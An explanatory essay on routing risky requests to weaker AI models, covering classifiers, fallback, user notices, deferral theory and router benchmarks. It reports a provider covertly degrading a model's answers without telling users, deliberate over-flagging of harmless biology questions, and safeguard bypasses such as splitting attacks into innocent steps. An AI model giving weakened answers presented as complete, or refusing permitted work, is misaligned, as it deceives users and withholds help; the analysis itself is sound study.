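# Routing Risky Requests to Weaker AI Models, and What Users Should Be Told

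## What happens when a risky request is sent to a weaker model

Companies that sell access to AI models usually offer several, some more capable than others, and let the user pick. Safety routing means choosing the model based on how risky a request looks, which can override the user's choice. In one form, called fallback, an automated check flags a request made to a strong model, and a less capable model answers instead.

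Suppose a graduate student is using Claude Fable 5, the most capable model Anthropic had made generally available when it was released in June 2026. She asks which changes to the shell of a simple virus would help it carry a gene therapy into liver cells. The question is ordinary medical research, but the skill needed to answer it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. She sees a notice that the model has switched, and the reply is labeled Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a large fraction of questions in virology, drug design and molecular design can trigger this switch, on both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

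### The path of a flagged request

The student's question goes to both Fable 5 and a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores requests or answers for risk. The classifier fires when the score exceeds a threshold that the provider set in advance. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request and on everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results, and material from connected services and memory. A PDF that the student attached could therefore make the classifier fire even if her question alone would not.

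Some providers check requests in stages. OpenAI's February 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, describes a fast first classifier that decides only whether content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second, reasoning model places the content in OpenAI's list of threats, which ranges from low-risk work that an attacker might misuse to plainly harmful actions. OpenAI uses the results to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track how each account behaves over time.

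When a classifier flags a request or a reply, the strong model stops, either before it has written anything or partway through its reply. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build products on its models, what happens next depends on whether the reply is streaming, meaning that text appears as the model produces it. If it is, the second model continues from the unfinished text, so two models can write a single reply. If it isn't, the system discards the unfinished text and the second model starts from the beginning.

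In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model after the flagged question until the user switches back, so if the student next asks for help with her bibliography, the weaker model does that too. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the classifiers check the whole conversation, including the original question. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

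For developers, a flagged request ends in a refusal unless they have set up fallback. If they set it up through Anthropic's servers, then for about an hour the system stores which model took over and can send later turns straight to that model. Those turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them, so the developer has to check the field that names the model. This information goes to the developer's software, and the person typing sees it only if the developer chooses to show it.

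### How the check goes wrong

A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more attackers but also flags more harmless users, such as students, and raising it does the opposite. Only a better classifier reduces both errors. Attackers also try to cause false negatives, for instance by splitting a large operation into steps that each look innocent. OpenAI lists this risk as under-studied.

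Even a good classifier will mostly flag harmless requests, because they far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 out of a million biology requests are harmful, and that the classifier catches 95 of those while flagging 1% of the rest. It would then flag about 10,000 harmless requests, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests would be harmful.

Anthropic accepts some of these errors on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look mild. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a safeguard, because an attacker who makes it only slightly past the boundary gets answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway.

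The student would call the switch a mistake because her purpose is benign. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope, and the company deliberately includes dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve good or bad ends, in that scope. By that definition, the classifier worked and her question is not a false positive. A provider could therefore publish a very low error rate even if its classifier frustrated many virologists.

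### Four possible responses

The same question about the viral shell can meet any of four responses.

| Response | Which model answers | What the student receives |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Fable 5 | The strong model's best suggestions |
| Fallback | Opus 5 | Suggestions from a model with less skill in biology |
| Refusal | None | A message that the request has stopped, or an error |
| Silent degradation | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | A reply that looks like the model's best work and is not |

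She could get the full answer if she worked for an organisation that Anthropic had vetted. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions a verification programme that gives life-sciences organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. If she had turned automatic switching off, she would get something close to a refusal, because a flagged request would pause the conversation until she edited the question or sent it to a weaker model herself.

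A refusal can come from a classifier or from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline some requests. Anthropic makes this distinction in a guide to billing. The two kinds of refusal may look alike to the user, but rewording a question to suit the model won't help if an attached file triggered the classifier. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a further variant, in which an extra check delays the reply and the product then either delivers or withholds it.

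Anthropic briefly built silent degradation into Fable 5 for requests about developing frontier AI systems, but not for biology requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model still replied to requests about frontier AI development, but Anthropic limited how effective the reply could be and did not tell the user. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible.

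An honest partial answer is not always clearly different from a degraded one. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to answer high-risk cybersecurity questions as helpfully as it can without giving the dangerous detail. If the reply makes clear that something is missing, it is a partial refusal, but if it seems complete, the user is in much the same position as under silent degradation, whatever the designers intended.

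### Why a provider might prefer fallback to refusal

In the invented example above, refusal would leave 10,000 people who asked harmless questions without an answer. Fallback gives them a reply from a model that is still good at most things. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal" when it announced Fable 5.

The security half of the argument depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what he could get from other sources. Fable 5 is dangerous in the wrong hands because of the abilities that weaker models and search engines lack. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology and so cannot give a malicious user as much help. If that is right, answering him with Opus 5 adds little risk, and the provider doesn't need to work out which of the users it flagged are malicious.

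When a classifier's mistakes do less harm, a developer can also use a less precise classifier and so release the model earlier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and estimates that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

All this assumes that the weaker model is worse at the dangerous task, which is not always true. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the technique and send such requests to Opus 4.8, but its own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. Switching models therefore withholds nothing by itself for those requests. Any protection has to come from Opus 4.8's own safeguards, or from keeping attackers further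 away from the tasks at which Fable 5 is stronger. Anthropic described the behaviour as a borderline case that exposed no unique capability, which fits the second explanation.

The size of the gap also explains why one model may answer a question that another sends to a weaker model. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that most concern the company, so Opus 5 has no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 is better at biology and sends dual-use questions to Opus 5. On both models, Anthropic blocks any attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning rather than rerouting it.

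### Routing for cost, for difficulty and for risk

Providers also route requests to save money or capacity, so a reply from a model the user did not pick may have nothing to do with danger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking, whatever the next question is about. Providers also route by difficulty, giving hard questions more computation. For example, business customers have a setting that controls whether ChatGPT automatically adds thinking time when the user has chosen the quick mode.

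Users can easily mix these up, and confusing cost with risk matters most because both can leave the user with a weaker model. A subscriber who has hit a usage limit can wait for it to reset, but waiting won't help the student, whose question will look just as risky next week. If the provider gives no reason for the switch, neither can tell whether waiting would help, and users may suspect that a measure described as safety is really there to save money.

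Risky requests can also be sent to a stronger model. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, whichever model the user had chosen. Its tests had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Which model is safer depends on the danger. The worry with the viral shell is that a strong model could help the wrong person, but when someone is in distress the worry is a careless reply, so the more careful model is safer.

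### What a user can be told

At the lowest level of disclosure, a provider tells users nothing. The next level is a policy notice, a general statement in documentation or terms that some requests are treated differently. Anthropic disclosed the original restriction on AI development in Fable 5 only this way, in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. A user who read that paragraph would have known that Anthropic weakened some answers, but couldn't have told whether a particular answer was one of them.

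An event notice is a message shown when a particular request gets different treatment. In June 2026, OpenAI was telling some users of its coding tools that their request needed extra safety checks, which could take time, and that they could choose to retry with a faster but possibly less capable model. Event notices can alarm people, and OpenAI now adds that seeing one does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation.

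The provider can also name the model that answered. Anthropic's apps show the name on the reply. In September 2025, ChatGPT named the model when users asked, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Disclosure on request is much weaker than a label, because users won't think to ask unless they suspect a switch.

A reason is even more informative. When a classifier blocks a request from a developer's product, Anthropic returns a category such as "bio" or "cyber" and a sentence of explanation, though both can be blank. The category identifies a policy area but not the passage that triggered the classifier, so a user whose attached file caused the block may keep rewording the wrong text.

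At the top of the scale, the user can do something about the decision. She may be able to stop the switch, report a mistake, appeal, or apply for trusted access, a programme that lifts some restrictions once the provider has checked who she is and what she wants the model for. Providers can also offer recourse when they block access instead of switching models. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which apply to developers, an organisation whose traffic looks suspicious can temporarily lose all access to a model, but it receives an error code and can ask support to restore access early. These options are not open to everyone. Anthropic's life-sciences programme takes applications from organisations that do research in the field, so the student with the gene-therapy question would need her university to apply.

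## The theory of deferral: coverage, error and cost

Deferral means passing a case from one decision-maker to another, as when a provider moves the student's question from Fable 5 to Opus 5. Decades before language models existed, engineers building machines to read printed characters worked out when deferral is worthwhile. Their rule compares the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of passing the case on. With a small change, it covers dangerous requests as well as wrong answers.

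### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, asked when a machine should guess at an unclear character and when it should leave it to a person. He published a rule for this in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

Let *m* be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. A correct reading costs Wc, an error costs We, and a rejection, which sends the character to a person, costs Wr. If the machine guesses, the expected cost is *m* × Wc + (1 − *m*) × We. If it rejects, the cost is Wr whatever the character was. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

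*m* × Wc + (1 − *m*) × We > Wr.

Subtracting Wc from both sides and dividing by (We − Wc) gives

1 − *m* > (Wr − Wc) / (We − Wc).

The left side is the chance that the best guess is wrong, and the right side is the threshold, *t*. Suppose a correct reading costs nothing, an error costs 10 and a person's time costs 1. Then *t* is 0.1, and the machine should reject any character that it has more than a 10% chance of misreading.

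To decide whether to answer or defer, a system only needs to determine whether its probability of being correct is above a threshold, not the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that answers whenever its confidence is above 80%. That system should answer whether its confidence is 88% or 96%.

Rejection also discards correct readings, and Chow showed how to work out how many from the threshold. Characters exactly at a threshold of 0.1 are misread one time in ten, so rejecting another hundred of them avoids about 10 errors and loses about 90 correct readings. At a threshold of 0.01, rejecting another hundred avoids about one error and loses about 99 correct readings. Each further cut in the error rate therefore loses more correct readings per error avoided than the one before.

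Chow also found that an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without finding the errors. This works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class did better on remote-sensing images. A provider whose risk scores are too high in biology and too low in cybersecurity would have the same reason to set a separate threshold for each field.

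### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule needs a penalty for every outcome, which is hard to set when errors and rejections do different kinds of damage. A designer can choose a target instead. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such targets with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. In the paper's example, a designer accepts at most 2% error and wants the largest coverage within that limit.

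Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and a confidence score sorts them into five groups of 200. The model gets 1% wrong in the most confident group, then 3%, 6%, 15% and 35% as confidence falls (the numbers are invented). Deferring the least confident group, then the next, and so on traces a risk-coverage curve.

| Coverage | Errors that remain | Selective risk | Errors avoided by the last step | Correct answers given up by the last step |
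|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 | 12% | | |
| 80% | 50 | 6.3% | 70 | 130 |
| 60% | 20 | 3.3% | 30 | 170 |
| 40% | 8 | 2% | 12 | 188 |
| 20% | 2 | 1% | 6 | 194 |

A designer with a 2% limit has to defer 600 of the 1,000 questions. A designer who uses Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.1 defers 400, leaving 60% coverage, because only the last two groups have error rates above 10%.

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that setting a penalty for rejection, capping the error rate and guaranteeing a level of coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected error and rejects those above a threshold. The three approaches differ only in how they set the threshold. A provider that promises to flag no more than a fixed share of conversations has therefore implicitly set a penalty for flagging.

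The coverage a model can keep under a given error limit depends heavily on the score used to rank its answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares scores for Qwen-7B, a small open model, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With a score based on the average likelihood of the words in the answer, the model could keep less than 1% of the questions at a 10% error rate. When it judged its own answers instead, it could keep 46%. At 80% coverage, switching to self-judgment with the same model lowered the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, self-judgment helped much less, and a score based on total likelihood did better.

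An error rate is hard to interpret without coverage, because any system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, adjusting one method until it answers the same share of questions as the other. If a method can answer at any level of coverage, the area under its curve of error rate against coverage can summarise its performance in a single number, with a smaller area meaning fewer errors across the range.

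Driving the error rate to zero can require a system to reject every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied a system that answers only when every hypothesis consistent with its training data gives the same answer. If one of those hypotheses is correct, the system never errs. With a finite number of hypotheses, the share of cases it rejects shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. But with infinitely many hypotheses, as when the system can draw any straight line between two classes, some patterns of data force it to reject everything. This worst case isn't typical, and they also proved that the system keeps useful coverage when the data follow a mixture of bell-shaped distributions. Still, a provider that demanded certainty would have no general guarantee that it could answer any requests.

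In safety routing, coverage is the share of requests that stays with the strong model, and the error that matters is giving a strong answer to a harmful request. In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million biology requests were harmful, and the classifier caught 95 of them while flagging 1% of the rest. About 990,000 requests stay with the strong model, and five of those are harmful. Routing therefore cuts the risk twentyfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000, and reduces coverage by 1%. That loss can be very uneven across users, because coverage might be nearly complete for people asking about exam revision and close to zero for virologists.

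### When the second decision-maker also makes mistakes

Chow assigned a fixed cost to passing a rejected character to a person. But that person will also misread some characters, and some kinds more than others. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) called the problem of accounting for these errors "learning to defer". They imagine a model that detects skin cancer and passes difficult cases to a doctor. The model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but it should keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

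Chow's approach is a special case of learning to defer. A system with a reject option incurs a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, whereas a system that learns to defer incurs the second decision-maker's loss on that case. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives coincide when the second decision-maker's loss is the same for every case, for example because it never errs.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should pass a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right on cases like it as the model's best answer is. For example, a model that is 60% sure should keep a case if the expert gets half of such cases right, but a model that is 90% sure should pass it on if the expert gets 95% right. If experts charge fees, the best choice is the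 one with the lowest expected total of fees and loss from errors, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) sets out.

Deferral can also be more unfair than either decision-maker alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on about 25,000 tweets labeled for hate speech and offensive language, using a simulated expert. They measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert. When they combined the two by deferring to whichever was more confident, the gap rose to 0.449. Testing a safety classifier and a fallback model separately therefore doesn't show how the pair will treat different groups of users.

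### Why training the parts separately can fail

The obvious way to build a deferring system is to train the model, separately estimate how often the expert is right, and defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the model. This works with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which it fails for a simple model that can only separate classes with a straight line. The data contain a large group of cases that the expert classifies perfectly and a small group that the expert can't handle. Training the model on all the cases produces a compromise line that separates neither group well. Training it jointly with the deferral rule can avoid this by leaving the large group to the expert and fitting the line to the small one.

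They then ran 200 simulated trials of a similar problem. Joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.39 percentage points of accuracy, but only with a version of their method in which the classifier ignores cases the expert gets right. The other versions matched separate training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy with 2,000 training images, against 62.33% for separate training. With the full training set, the advantage averaged about one point across simulated experts of different skill. Joint training helps most when data are scarce or the model is too simple for the task.

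Designers of either kind of system want to minimise the number of wrong final decisions, but a tiny adjustment to a model usually leaves that number unchanged, so training has no slope to follow. They therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines a surrogate as consistent if minimising it over all possible models leads to the same decisions as minimising the true loss. A system that minimises an inconsistent surrogate perfectly can still defer the wrong cases.

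Mozannar and Sontag gave the first consistent surrogate loss for deferral with more than two classes. They treat "defer" as an extra label. On each training example, the loss rewards a high score for the correct label and, if the expert was right, a high score for deferring as well. If the best label has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has a 90% chance, the ideal scores are 0.7/1.9, or 0.37, for the label and 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, for deferring. Dividing both by the same number preserves their order, so the system correctly defers.

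Consistency is a limited guarantee because it covers all possible models, while a real system can only choose among those its design allows. Realizable consistency fills part of this gap by requiring that, if some allowed pair of model and deferral rule makes no errors, minimising the surrogate will find a pair that is as good. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), Mozannar and Sontag's loss doesn't have this property, and a 2023 loss that does came without a proof of ordinary consistency. Researchers then looked for losses with both properties.

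### Routing among several models

A company that already has a range of models wants to learn only where to send each request. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this two-stage deferral, in contrast to one-stage deferral, which trains the predictor and the router together. Theorists have proved guarantees for both. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) bounds the extra deferral error by the extra surrogate error for the restricted families of models that designers use in practice.

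*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that those guarantees don't ensure that training goes well in systems with several experts. When all labels and experts share one probability distribution, adding a duplicate expert changes what the system learns even though the best decision stays the same. In the standard loss, a case that three experts get right counts four times as much in training as one that they all get wrong. An earlier fix rewarded only the highest-scoring correct expert, but this pushes down the scores of the other experts who were right, and the score of a specialist in rare cases may never recover.

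Montreuil and colleagues instead make a separate estimate of each expert's chance of being right. They proved that nearly minimizing their loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions, and that this guarantee doesn't weaken as experts are added, provided each keeps the same weight. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, their loss beat the standard one in all 36 matched comparisons. They tested it on small standard datasets, so its value for routing between large language models is still unknown.

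*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) deals with a problem closer to safety routing. When one expert is the right choice for most cases, two-stage systems tend to choose that expert too often. The paper corrects this with losses that require different margins of confidence for different experts, and reports gains on image classification and language-model routing. The imbalance in safety routing can be extreme. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a router that always picks the strong model routes 99.99% of requests correctly but stops no attackers.

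Routers also have to learn from incomplete feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that passes cases to human experts with limited time. The system can learn the model's accuracy only from cases that the experts review, and each review makes other cases wait longer. Similarly, a provider that reviews only flagged requests never sees the harmful ones that its classifier missed.

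### From wrong answers to harmful ones

Ordinary deferral uses a second decision-maker for its skill, whereas fallback uses the weaker model because it lacks skill at something dangerous, so the cost rule needs different quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful. Let dv be the usefulness the user loses if the weak model answers a harmless request, and let dh be the harm avoided if it answers a harmful one.

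Fallback loses dv with probability 1 − *p* and avoids dh with probability *p*. It beats the strong model when

*p* × dh > (1 − *p*) × dv,

which rearranges to

*p* > dv / (dv + dh).

Suppose a harmless request is worth 10 if the strong model answers it and 7 if the weak model does. A harmful request does damage of 10,000 with the strong model and 100 with the weak one, and refusing either kind of request is worth 0. Then dv is 3 and dh is 9,900, so fallback beats the strong model once *p* exceeds 3/9,903, or about 0.03%. The weak model does some harm too, so refusal beats fallback once 100 × *p* exceeds 7 × (1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 7/107, or about 6.5%.

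| Chance that the request is harmful | Value of strong answer | Value of fallback | Value of refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0 | Strong model |
| 0.05% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 0 | Fallback |
| 1% | −90.1 | 5.9 | 0 | Fallback |
| 10% | −991 | −3.7 | 0 | Refusal |

*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the two thresholds of a system that accepts cases beyond one threshold, rejects those beyond the other and abstains in between. Each threshold depends on its own costs. Safety routing sends the middle cases to the weak model instead of abstaining.

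The earlier biology classifier illustrates these numbers. Before any check, 0.01% of requests are harmful, so the provider should let the strong model answer everyone. Among flagged requests, about 0.9% are harmful, and falling back to the weak model is clearly best. Under this rule, the student's request goes to the weak model even though she is harmless, because a single harmful answer cancels out the strong model's extra usefulness to 3,300 harmless users.

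Adding fallback helps some users and hurts others. If the provider could only answer fully or refuse, it would refuse once *p* passed 10/10,010, or about 0.1%. With fallback, requests between 0.03% and 6.5% get a weaker answer. Within that range, users whose requests are above 0.1% benefit because they would otherwise have been refused, but those whose requests are below 0.1% lose the strong answer they would have received. A provider that introduces fallback can therefore restrict more requests while refusing fewer, and refusal figures alone would not show the added restrictions.

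The result is sensitive to dh, the strong model's extra harm, which is also the hardest quantity to estimate. If dh were ten times smaller, the lower threshold would rise to about 0.3%, and if it were ten times larger, the threshold would fall to about 0.003%. Experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten about the harm from a biological attack. If the two models are equally dangerous, dh is zero and fallback is never worthwhile. This was nearly the case for Opus 4.8 and the software vulnerabilities, leaving aside that model's own safeguards.

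The rule also treats *p* as fixed, although attackers will change their wording once they learn what triggers the classifier. It also adds together losses that fall on different people. The student bears the loss of usefulness, the public bears most of the harm, and the provider chooses the numbers. A provider that worried mainly about bad publicity would set dh too high for harms that get news coverage and too low for harms that nobody would trace back to it.

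### What a notice is worth to the user

The value of 7 for a weak answer depends partly on what the user does with it. If she knows that a weaker model answered, she can check the answer more carefully. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause outweighs the effort of checking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses a condition of the same form for a system that pays to consult an expert. Consulting is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

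Suppose, again for illustration, that an undetected error costs the user 50 and checking an answer costs 4. The strong model is wrong 5% of the time and the weak model 15%. An answer from the strong model carries an expected loss of 2.5, so it isn't worth checking. An answer from the weak model carries an expected loss of 7.5, so it is worth checking, but a user who doesn't know that the weak model answered will assume that the strong one did and skip the check. Telling her is therefore worth 3.5, the expected loss of 7.5 that she avoids minus the 4 she spends on checking.

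With these costs, the user should check any answer with an error rate above 8%. A notice changes her behaviour only if the weak model's error rate is above 8% and the strong model's is below it. If the weak model were wrong 7% of the time, she would be right to skip the check whichever model answered, and if the strong model were wrong 10% of the time, she would already be checking everything. Telling people matters most when the fallback is much worse than the chosen model at the task and a mistake would be expensive.

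The example assumes that checking catches every error. If it catches 80% of them, checking a weak answer saves 6 and costs 4, so the notice is worth 2. If it catches fewer than about 53%, checking costs more than it saves, and the notice is worth nothing by this measure. The student may be in that position if her only way to check a suggestion about a viral shell is an experiment that takes months.

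It also assumes that the user knows both error rates, which few users do. Someone who thinks the weak model is wrong 6% of the time will skip the check even after reading the notice. The notice can also leave someone who is too suspicious worse off. If the weak model is as reliable as the strong one on her kind of question, but she concludes from the notice that it is wrong 15% of the time, she will spend 4 on a check to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. A notice that named the model and gave its error rate on similar questions would avoid both problems.

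With the same numbers, a policy notice is a poor substitute for an event notice. Suppose the user knows from the documentation what share of her answers comes from the weak model, but not which ones. If the share is below 30%, the average error rate stays under 8%, so she checks nothing and loses 3.5 on each weak answer. Above 30%, she checks everything and wastes 1.5 on each strong answer. An event notice is worth an average of 0.035 per answer to someone who gets the weak model 1% of the time, which may be why a provider would think it unimportant. For a virologist who gets the weak model half the time, it is worth 0.75 per answer, about twenty times as much.

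Besides checking an answer, users can try again or give up. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider that sends each task to either a standard model or a slower reasoning model, and may move the task to the reasoning model if the standard one fails. Suppose solving the task is worth 1 to the user. Each attempt by the standard model succeeds 30% of the time, and she counts the delay as a loss of 0.4. For the reasoning model, the figures are 80% and 0.5. Mahmood's formula implies that after the standard model fails, she should continue only if the chance of moving to the reasoning model is at least 21%. To apply this rule, she needs to know the routing policy and both success rates. Mahmood assumes she does, but notes that real products may reveal which model was chosen without revealing the policy or the success rates.

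Mahmood also finds that the best route for the provider can be bad for the user. The provider minimises its computing costs plus the expected revenue it loses when users give up. If users are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions, the provider can save money by slowing its models so that users abandon their tasks. Mahmood does not model harmful requests, but weaker models usually cost less to run, so a provider may have a financial reason to set a safety threshold too low.

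Not telling users about the switch also changes when fallback is worthwhile. Suppose that both examples measure value on the same scale, and that the earlier value of 7 for a weak answer assumed the user knew to check it. Without a notice, the weak answer is worth 3.5, so dv rises from 3 to 6.5. Fallback then beats the strong model only above a risk of about 0.07%, up from 0.03%, and refusal beats fallback above about 3.4%, down from 6.5%. A provider that hides the switch should therefore use fallback for a narrower range of requests than one that announces it, unless the announcement helps attackers enough to change the harm used in the calculation.

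## What tests of model cascades and routers found

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system then decides whether to keep that answer or pass the request to a stronger model. A router picks a model from the request alone, before any model has answered. A cascade can evaluate an actual answer, but it pays for the cheap model's attempt even when it discards the result. Researchers have mostly tested systems built to save money, so only some of their findings apply to safety routing.

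### How cascades and routers work

Chen, Zaharia and Zou built an early cascade of language models in *FrugalGPT* (2023). A small scoring model takes the request and the first model's answer and rates how reliable the answer is, from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request goes to the next model. If it reaches the last model, that model's answer is always used. One test was to tell from financial headlines which way the gold price was moving. The cascade kept an answer from GPT-J, a small model, only if it scored above 0.96. Otherwise, it tried a second cheap model with a threshold of 0.37, then called GPT-4 if that model's answer also scored too low. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 for everything and was slightly more accurate.

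Many cascades use the first model's confidence to decide whether to call the second. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule, as with deferral to an expert, compares both models' chances of being right and accounts for the cost of calling the second. Using only the first model's confidence can fail if the second model is a specialist, if the correct answers are so noisy that neither model can beat chance, or if requests differ from the training data.

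In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to estimate, from the request alone, the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. A router sends the request to the strong model if this estimate reaches a threshold. The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. On MT Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, the best router closed half of the quality gap between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4 while sending 13% of requests to GPT-4. Choosing requests at random would have required sending 49% to achieve the same result.

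The routers did much worse on unfamiliar questions. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, those trained only on the votes did little better than random routing. After Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 exam questions, less than 2% of the training data, the best router had to send 35% of questions to GPT-4 to close half the gap, down from 45%.

Anthropic's fallback works like a router when a classifier flags the request, and like a cascade when a classifier flags the reply partway through, except that the strong model goes first.

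### How much routing improves average results

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 datasets. With a pool of 13 leading models, the best methods either raised average accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5, the best single model, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several methods did worse than sending every request to GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own pool of models, and FrugalGPT had difficulty cutting costs without losing accuracy.

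In a second pool of 20 small models, elaborate routers did about as well as one that groups similar questions and uses the model that does best on each group. Li and colleagues suspect that most of the gain comes from telling broad subjects apart, such as mathematics from programming. The routers did poorly on questions that few models could answer. On the 12% of test questions that at most three models answered correctly, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) puts a perfect router roughly twenty points above the best real one.

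Cascades also brought useful but limited gains. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine ways of scoring answers. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing.

Bouchard traced this to the scores. A score's AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones have an AUROC of 1. Real confidence scores in the two-model cascades reached AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. With simulated scores at 0.9, adding a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. But the gain disappeared at the same AUROC when the scores partly reflected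 how hard a question was for every model, because the cascade then passed on questions that the next model also got wrong. Researchers may have overlooked this problem, since *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found no earlier cascade study that compared its score with a prediction of difficulty from the question text alone.

### A router with a guaranteed failure rate

Most routers come with no guarantee about how often the cheap model will fail on the requests it receives. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, built a router with such a guarantee. They adapted a method that Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, had tested on 35 datasets. Their router sends each question to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which costs about 24.5 times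 as much per question.

"Safety" in the title means correctness, not freedom from harm. Uddin and Bauer count a question as unsafe to route to Mixtral only if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. If both get it wrong, they count the question as safe, because using the cheaper model doesn't lose a correct answer.

Uddin and Bauer's gate, which decides whether Mixtral or GPT-4 answers a question, first turns the question into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then estimates the chance that the question is safe for Mixtral. To set the threshold for sending questions to Mixtral, they use a separate set of calibration questions. For each possible threshold, they count the unsafe questions among those that score at or above it, then use that count to calculate a Clopper-Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true failure rate at a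 chosen level of confidence. The gate uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the permitted failure rate. If no threshold qualifies, every question goes to GPT-4.

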